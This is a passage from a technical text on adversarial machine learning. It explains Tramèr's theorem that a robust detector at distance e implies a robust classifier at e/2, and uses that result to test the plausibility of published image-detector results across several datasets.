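The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

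1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within distance e/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and use the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Now suppose that the original system is robust on x, and an attacker changes x into x̂ by at most e/2. The new classifier must still answer y:

1. If the system accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within e of x.
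2. If the system rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty. The clean image x is itself within e/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead of x. But the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most e/2 + e/2 = e.
4. The system accepts x′, and x′ is within e of x, so its label must be y.

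The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of e/2 on every image where the original system is robust to changes of e. It is also at least as accurate as the original system on clean images, because it copies every label that system gives.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

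The search in the second step is the difficult part. For a small colour image and an e/2 of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. The search can stop at the first image the detector accepts, but no known method is sure to find one quickly when the detector is a neural network.

Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of e/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of e. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within e/2. Suppose an attacker changes x, whose correct label is y, by at most e into x̂, and the detector accepts x̂. The point midway between them is within e/2 of both. It has the label y because the classifier is robust on x, and it has the same label as x̂ because the detector would otherwise have rejected x̂. So the label of x̂ is also y.

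Zhang and colleagues' simpler detector, which searches the surroundings of an input for another label, approximates this construction.

### What the reduction implies for published results

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a paper reports false positives, missed attacks and errors on clean images, the system's robust accuracy is at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images).

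This is a cautious estimate, because one image may count under several headings. The theorem turns it into a claim about a classifier at half the perturbation size, which can be compared with the best real classifiers. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 detectors, and 12 implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. The table includes several detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Largest change | Implied robust accuracy | Best real classifier at half that size |
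|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Digits | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| *NIC* | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Noise and log-odds | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

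None of the 12 papers presented its result as a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks the more likely explanation is that most had tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. The comparison can show that a detector's results are plausible, but not that the detector works. For example, the noise test passes the comparison, but a custom attack later exposed its flaws.

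Even results against informed attackers can be implausible. Tramèr describes a 2021 detector that reportedly withstood an informed attacker who could change images of digits by an L2 distance of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The verifier passes the same check. On CIFAR-10, its 5.6% false positives, 57.2% accepted attacks and 7.0% clean errors add up to about 70%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4/255. The reverse construction turns that classifier into a slow detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, so there should be room for improvement if someone can find a fast version.

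Certified defences, whose guarantees don't depend on the attacker's skill, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector by other researchers reached 37% for perturbations up to 8/255.

The argument against the 12 detectors still assumes that robust classification is hard for reasons beyond the computation it needs. Otherwise, detection could be easy without contradicting the theorem. Tramèr thinks the assumption probably holds, since the shortage seems to be of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but this doesn't carry over to new images. The construction needs no additional training data, so a robust detector would get around that shortage. But this evidence comes from current methods, and Tramèr acknowledges that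 the question is open.

Combining detectors doesn't avoid the theorem, because a combination is itself a detector. The logit gap makes no difference either, since the definition of robustness covers every adversarial example within e, however confident the classifier is. However, the third step of the proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't obey it.

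The theorem also concerns only the worst case. An unaware attacker doesn't search for inputs that the detector misses, so Argos can catch most of that attacker's examples without implying anything remarkable about classification. An adversarial example may also exist within e but take a lot of time or many queries to find. A detector that increases the time or number of queries needed can help a defender who limits how many inputs each user may submit, even though an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually get past it.
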